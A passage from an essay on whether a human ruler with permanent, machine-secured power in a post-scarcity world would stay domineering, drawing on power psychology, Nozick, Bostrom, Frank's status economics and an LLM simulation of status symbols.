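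*Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* provides some evidence that feeling powerful makes people overconfident in their decisions. In its experiments, this didn't happen when the researchers made people feel incompetent in the area where they had power. An adviser who pointed out the ruler's mistakes might therefore help, if the ruler listened.

### A safe position in a laboratory

Even the most secure leader in these experiments had an experimenter above them. Their power lasted one session and covered a small task, and then they went back to being ordinary students. Someone who knows this has good reason to behave decently. A ruler for life would have far more time to get used to obedience and to forget what it was like to need permission.

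Leaders outside the laboratory have usually had to worry about the people below them too. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists ways that followers restrain leaders, from ridicule to desertion and assassination. A ruler guarded by machines could ignore nearly all of these methods.

A ruler's security has two effects that the experiments can't separate. It removes the fear that makes some leaders sabotage talented people, but also the fear that restrains others. Which effect is larger probably depends on the person. A ruler who killed people only because he was afraid of them should improve, while one who had wanted to humiliate people but worried about the consequences should get worse.

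### Who ends up in power?

Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* describes research in which people put in charge of a joint task expressed their real feelings more openly than their subordinates did. If power mainly reveals what people are already like, who gets it matters a great deal.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) argues that someone willing to seize power is more likely than average to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate people). Such people may also be good at getting power. Maner and Case describe a study in which small groups solved a problem together. Members whom others rated as dominant had a lot of influence over the group's decision, as did members whom others admired. *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (Mayiwar, Løhre and colleagues, 2025) reports that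 people with a strong desire for status also tend to be overconfident. Rulers who had fought for their position might therefore be especially likely to think they didn't need advice.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers for how strong this selection is, shows how much it could matter. If a share *f* of people have some trait, and it makes them *k* times as likely as others to seize power, the chance that the ruler has it is

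*kf*/(*kf* + 1 − *f*).

The table assumes that 1% of people are truly cruel. It also assumes that 30% like having power over others, which is roughly what Pikulina and Tergiman found among their students.

| How many times as likely people with the trait are to seize power | Chance that the ruler is truly cruel | Chance that the ruler likes power over others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 1% | 30% |
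| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 10 | 9% | 81% |
| 50 | 34% | 96% |

The optimist's range of 1–10% for a horrible ruler is therefore reasonable if cruel people are up to about 11 times as likely as others to seize power. But even if people who enjoy power over others are only modestly more likely to seize it, the ruler is more likely than not to be one of them. We should worry less about sadists than about rulers who mean well but like people to depend on them.

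Selection could be weaker than this. People often gain power by seeming trustworthy, and some of them may actually be trustworthy. Someone could also end up in charge without planning to, as a president might if they happened to be in office when AI became powerful enough. Forethought adds that people with dark-triad traits often mistreat others to get something, which a world leader surrounded by abundance would have less reason to do. But abundance would not restrain a ruler who simply enjoys being obeyed.

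### Evidence that could settle the argument

Historians could compare how rulers behaved before and after they defeated their last serious rivals. If most became milder, as Augustus did, that would strengthen the case that secure power calms the desire to dominate. But Stalin had beaten his main rivals by the end of the 1920s, and his secret police still shot hundreds of thousands of people in 1937 and 1938. He may still have felt threatened, since he expected a war and saw conspiracies everywhere. To rule out fear as the explanation, historians would need to study rulers who both were safe and felt safe, and there have been very few.

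We may soon learn more about whether powerful people want honest advisers, because presidents and company heads can already choose between an AI that contradicts them and one that praises them. The optimists' case would be stronger if powerful people usually chose the AI that contradicts them and kept using it after it had embarrassed them. If they asked for praise more often as they gained power, the pessimists would probably be right about the ruler's adviser too.

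Better experiments are also possible. Sturm and Antonakis, in *Interpersonal Power* (2013), urge researchers to give people real power with real stakes. An experiment could put people in charge of a small workplace for several months, guarantee their position and pay, and let them require staff to ask permission for things that don't affect the work. Optimists should expect most managers to drop these rules as they relaxed, while pessimists should expect them to add more. The researchers could also tell some managers that their staff respected them and others that they didn't, to test whether Fast and colleagues' result holds over months. One limitation is that the staff would have to be free to quit, while a post-scarcity ruler's subjects might not be.

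## Could these desires be met without putting real people beneath anyone?

If security doesn't calm a ruler's desire to stand above others, something harmless might still satisfy it. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" where machines do everything people need done. Even there, he says in the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia* (2024), two billionaires who both want the world's biggest yacht can't both have it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), thinks Bostrom underrates this problem. He adds that people can't all control each other either, though a despot could control everyone else.

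A ruler who wants rank or control could look for it in contests, among paid volunteers or among machines, or could try to stop wanting it.

### Many ladders

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people judge themselves by how they compare with others on the qualities they think important. He imagined a man in a remote mountain village who sinks 15 basketball shots out of 150 when his neighbours sink only one. The man thinks he is very good until Jerry West, a professional star, arrives. Making everyone better at basketball would not help, because people take no pride in what all their neighbours can do. Nozick thought it more promising for people to disagree about which qualities matter.

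Suppose that, of three friends, Maya sings best, Tom cooks best and Lena plays chess best. If all three care most about singing, only Maya can be proud of coming first, but if each cares most about their own best skill, all of them can. Nozick added that people need some others to share their view of what is important, since it is hard to feel proud of a talent nobody else values.

Sport and games already provide many such rankings, and machines that outperform people need not spoil them. Interest in chess has grown since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*. Bostrom points out that golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but following the rules against this is part of their goal. Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, praises its proposal for a culture that would teach people to enjoy hobbies, sport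 and the arts when they no longer have jobs.

Scott Alexander is less sure that sport would survive. In his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, he imagines a computer that predicts from someone's genes exactly how much they will lift after a year of training. Contests would be dull, and if athletes had robot bodies, the richest owner would win. This is a serious problem for weightlifting but less of one for games in which opponents try to surprise each other. The players could also agree to use the same equipment, though a ruler might break the agreement.

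In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns expects AI to multiply status ladders by making it cheap to produce things for tiny audiences. But she adds that each ladder can still be steep. The best reviewer of fountain pens may have nearly all the readers, and the tenth-best hardly any. Someone near the bottom of every ladder they care about would gain little from having more of them.

The post *everyone can be high status in utopia* argues that distance would also help, because people compare themselves with their own circle and could ignore an emperor they never heard about. If minds ran a billion times faster than ours, light would travel only about a foot in each second they experienced. News would seem to take ages to arrive, and communities would lose touch and form their own hierarchies. Subjects might then forget the emperor, but only if the emperor left them alone.

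A more likely problem is that one ranking would come to matter more than the others. *the permanent underclass* argues that people will compete for political and social standing when material goods no longer set them apart. It reports that members of China's Communist Party earn roughly 10–25% more than comparable non-members. Louis XIV's nobles could ride, dance or write verse, but Willemyns notes that closeness to the king was what counted at Versailles. A ruler who controlled every house and machine would have even more to offer favourites, so a brilliant chess player might still envy a mediocre one who was close to the ruler.

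The ruler couldn't easily solve this by ordering people to value different things. Nozick warned that if a whole society joined in a central effort to downgrade some ranking, people would start ranking each other by their contributions to it. An official appointed to promote diverse kinds of excellence would soon be the person everyone wanted to impress. The ruler would do better to give people secure property and stop handing out favours, so that nobody had much to gain from being close to him.

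Losing at chess does little harm, because the winner has no power over the loser once the game ends. Contests could therefore satisfy a ruler who wants to excel at something, provided his opponents dare to beat him. They offer much less to a ruler who wants to rank above people in everything, or to give them orders outside the game.

### How a handbag acquires prestige

It would help if someone could steer people towards harmless status symbols. In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (2026), Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulated how status symbols arise. They used a language model to play 50 characters from Los Angeles, who shopped for food, gadgets, clothes and accessories over five simulated days. Each day ended with a first date. Before the pair talked, each character learned of one thing the other was wearing, such as a Rolex watch.

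In the theory behind the simulation, people don't work out what a status symbol will gain them. They ask what someone like them does in a situation like this, and answer from what they have seen others do. Suppose one character buys a handbag and her date admires it. Both remember this, which makes the bag seem a more suitable thing to buy. The theory predicts that

*p*(buy | *c*, *m*) > *p*(buy | *c*),

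where *c* is the situation and *m* is the memory of seeing other people with such things. More purchases mean that more people see the bag, so demand feeds itself.

Cross and colleagues compared these characters with others who shopped but never went on dates.

| Version of the simulation | Status goods as a share of purchases | Status goods as a share of bids |
|---|---|---|
| Real brands, no dates | 21% | 12% |
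| Real brands, with dates | 35% | 31% |
| Real brands, with dates and fixed prices | 48% | 45% |
| Invented brands, no dates | 18% | 19% |
| Invented brands, with dates | 29% | 33% |

Cross and colleagues conclude from the fixed-price version that social contact drives demand for status goods and that high prices are only a result. Their test shows that demand can grow without prices rising. But they fixed prices at their starting level, where luxury brands cost more than ordinary ones, so the characters could still have wanted the goods partly because they were expensive. The invented brands also had luxury prices and descriptions, which may have helped the language model recognise them as luxuries.

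Some results suggest that nearly anything can become a status symbol. In one run, the price of a Beanie Baby, a cheap stuffed toy, rose from $9 to $200. In another experiment, characters chose a colour for their social media banner at no cost, and dating made those in Los Angeles more likely to choose green. Dating also raised the share of characters who chose a large public donation to charity, over a small anonymous one or none, from 26% to 35%. The recipients would presumably not mind if some donors gave to show off.

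The researchers also tried to steer demand. After five days, they added "influencers" who called mainstream luxuries inauthentic and praised either vintage or streetwear items. A film camera sold for up to $6,100 in one run when they praised vintage items, and a pair of trainers reached $3,400 when they praised streetwear. But the Chanel handbag, the original favourite, kept its high price in both cases. If people behave the same way, having servants might remain prestigious even if a ruler made rose gardens prestigious too.

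The simulation is weak evidence about how people behave. The language model learned from human writing, which is full of stories about luxury and envy, and five days is a short time for a fashion to develop or die. The characters also mostly wanted things they had seen others wear, which is more a desire to match people than to outrank them. Cross and colleagues didn't test whether a character who owned the only Rolex would mind if everyone got one.

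Steering would therefore change what people compete over, but might do little to reduce how badly they want to win. That could still prevent a lot of harm. In *The Melancholy of Subculture Society*, Gwern jokes about people envying a larger collection of trinkets on someone's phone strap, a rivalry that doesn't require anyone to submit. Courtiers would probably copy a ruler who showed off roses instead of footmen. But the ruler would first have to prefer roses, and roses can't satisfy someone who enjoys being obeyed.

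### Paying people to rank lower

A ruler who insists on having real people below him could look for volunteers. In *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), the economist Robert Frank treated high rank as something people buy from those beneath them. Nobody can rank near the top of a firm unless others rank near the bottom. If those at the bottom dislike their position and are free to leave, they will move to a firm where they rank higher, and some of their former colleagues will then be at the bottom. Anyone who wants to stay at the top must therefore make it worthwhile for others to stay below.

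Suppose Carla produces $300 of goods a day and Dev $200, and each could earn that much working alone. If they work together, Carla enjoys being the better worker and would give up as much as $40 a day for it. Dev dislikes being the worse one and wants at least $25 a day to put up with it. They could agree that Carla gets $270 and Dev gets $230. She pays $30 for something worth $40 to her, he receives $30 for something that costs him $25, and both are better off than apart. If first place were worth only $20 to Carla, she wouldn't pay the $25 Dev requires, and they would work separately.

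Frank found that pay within firms varies less than output, as this argument predicts. Other explanations are possible, since employers can't measure output exactly and workers may like a steady wage. He also used the argument to defend redistributive taxes. He reasoned that if poorer citizens could easily leave and found their own country, richer ones would have to pay them to stay in order to keep their own high rank.

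Carla's payment also narrows the gap between them from $100 a day to $40. That is fine if she only cares about being the better worker, but someone who wanted to be far richer than everyone else would be shrinking the gap they were paying for.

The price of low rank depends entirely on what Dev would have if he refused.

| Dev's alternative | The least he would accept for second place |
|---|---|
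| He leaves with his tools and earns $200 | $225 |
| He may leave, but Carla keeps his tools, so he earns $50 | $75 |
| He may not leave | Whatever Carla chooses to give him |

In the second row, Dev is legally free to go and still accepts far less than he produces. Frank's argument therefore works only if people can leave and take with them what they need to live well. It fails under a ruler of the whole world, because people have no other country to go to. It also fails under a ruler of one country who owns all the machines or can cancel people's right to leave.

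If subjects have their own machines and somewhere else to live, a ruler could still attract enough volunteers to staff a palace, but he couldn't buy the submission of a whole population. He would also have to let his courtiers quit, and someone who wants power over people may find that intolerable.

### Subordinates that are not people

Machines could serve as permanent subordinates. The post *everyone can be high status in utopia* supports a proposal from an earlier piece, "Rubber Souls", to build "underpeople" who have no moral worth, perhaps because they are not conscious, and let them fill the bottom of society for ever. One commenter replied that machines are already such an underclass.

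Shortform's *1-Page Book Summary of Deep Utopia* reports Bostrom's point that adding ordinary people to the bottom of the hierarchy would require the population to grow exponentially. If a billion people each wanted ten subordinates, they would need ten billion more people, who would then want a hundred billion. Underpeople could avoid this growth because their makers could create them without a desire for rank.

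The ruler might not value deference from something that feels nothing. The post argues that he could value it, because people have only a crude sense of what counts as a person and readily treat chatbots, animals and even objects as people. Bostrom likewise suspects that people who grew up with artificial companions might stop asking whether they were conscious. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, said that talking to AIs would lose much of its meaning for him if they weren't conscious. Both reactions seem common enough that we can't predict which one the ruler would have.

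The answer also depends on which desire the ruler has. If he wants praise for his symphony, an AI that judged music well and was free to criticise could tell him it was good, and he might be as pleased as a chess player whose computer rates her move the best available. The AI wouldn't need to feel anything. But he would have to leave its judgment alone, and then it might tell him the symphony was bad.

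Someone who enjoys giving orders might be satisfied with lifelike robots, at least while he forgot they were robots. Alexander suggests that bored utopians could live as Napoleon for a century in a simulation, with little or no memory of their real lives. If the simulated soldiers felt nothing, the battles would hurt nobody. But Nozick argued that most people would refuse to plug into an "experience machine", because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had. A ruler who wanted to command real people would have the same reason to refuse.

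Artificial subordinates are least useful for satisfying the desire for rank because every household could have them, so a ruler might still want real people as subordinates. Ordinary people might be content with robot subordinates of their own, which would spare them some envy.

If artificial subordinates have experiences, their maker has only moved the harm from people to them. He may also have multiplied it, because factories can produce servants far faster than people can have children. He might not know whether the servants suffer, but even a 1% chance that a million of them do is as bad, in expectation, as certain suffering for 10,000.

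One obvious option is to build servants who love serving. *everyone can be high status in utopia* suggests that these "underpeople" could be pleased to agree with everything their owners said. On the welfare view, this might harm nobody if they were truly happy. Relational egalitarians would still object to creating beings who can never want to be anyone's equal. I find that objection fairly strong, since we would be appalled if parents did this to a child.

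Artificial servants who were happy to serve would not satisfy every ruler. One who wants to overcome resistance, like O'Brien in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, needs a victim who minds being dominated. The more closely an artificial victim resembled such a person, the more reason there would be to protect it from him.

### Wanting something else

Perhaps a ruler could get rid of the desire itself. According to *New Book Summary*, Bostrom expects human nature to become "fully malleable" in a solved world, and calls the power to alter one's own inner states "autopotency". With this power, someone who hated coming second could stop hating it.

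A ruler who values superiority has a reason to refuse to have that desire removed. He would judge the change by his current values, so he would see a future in which he no longer tries to stay on top as a loss. Telling him that he would be just as happy afterwards wouldn't help. Most parents would refuse a drug that made them stop caring about their children, however cheerful it left them, because they want their children to do well and not just to feel content themselves.

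People do try to lose some desires, though. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished an addict who hates his craving from one who is glad to have it. A ruler might resemble the first if envy kept him awake, or if he often humiliated friends and regretted it. He could then remove the desire, as a gambler bans himself from a casino. But if he was proud of his ambition, or thought it had made him great, he would resemble the second addict and keep it.

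He might also give up the desire for the sake of his subjects. But a ruler who cared enough about them to do that would probably free them anyway, unless he didn't trust himself to do it. Altering desires would therefore mainly help rulers who already wanted to behave better.

The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* that Bostrom writes for people much like himself, and says little about honour or "enjoying the lamentations of those you conquer". This is a fair warning about rulers, because a man who has fought his way to power may think rivalry is the best thing about him, even if an academic may think of it as an embarrassing habit.

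Rivals have a better reason to stop wanting first place than a ruler who has already won. Bostrom notes that some competition is a failure of coordination, so everyone would gain by stopping together. If two rulers both stopped caring about first place, they could keep the resources they would have used fighting over it. Each would need proof that the other had really changed. Schwitzgebel's argument suggests that such a truce might not last among many competitors, because those who kept expanding would crowd out those who had lost interest. A ruler who had beaten everybody would have no one left to make a deal with, and his desire for superiority would do him very little harm.

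The people below him would suffer more from wanting to be first, so he could offer to remove that desire. Some might gladly accept, and if they could refuse without losing anything, it would be hard to object. But it would be much more convenient for him to change everyone without asking. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state conditions children of the lower castes to be glad they weren't born into a higher one, so they don't feel humiliated and nobody has to force them to work.

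A ruler who only wanted first place would have little need to change what his subjects want, because he could stay first even if they wanted his place. A ruler who wanted to be obeyed without complaint would be very tempted to change them. Afterwards his subjects would say they were happy, and they might be right, but they would have lost the ability to object to what he had done.
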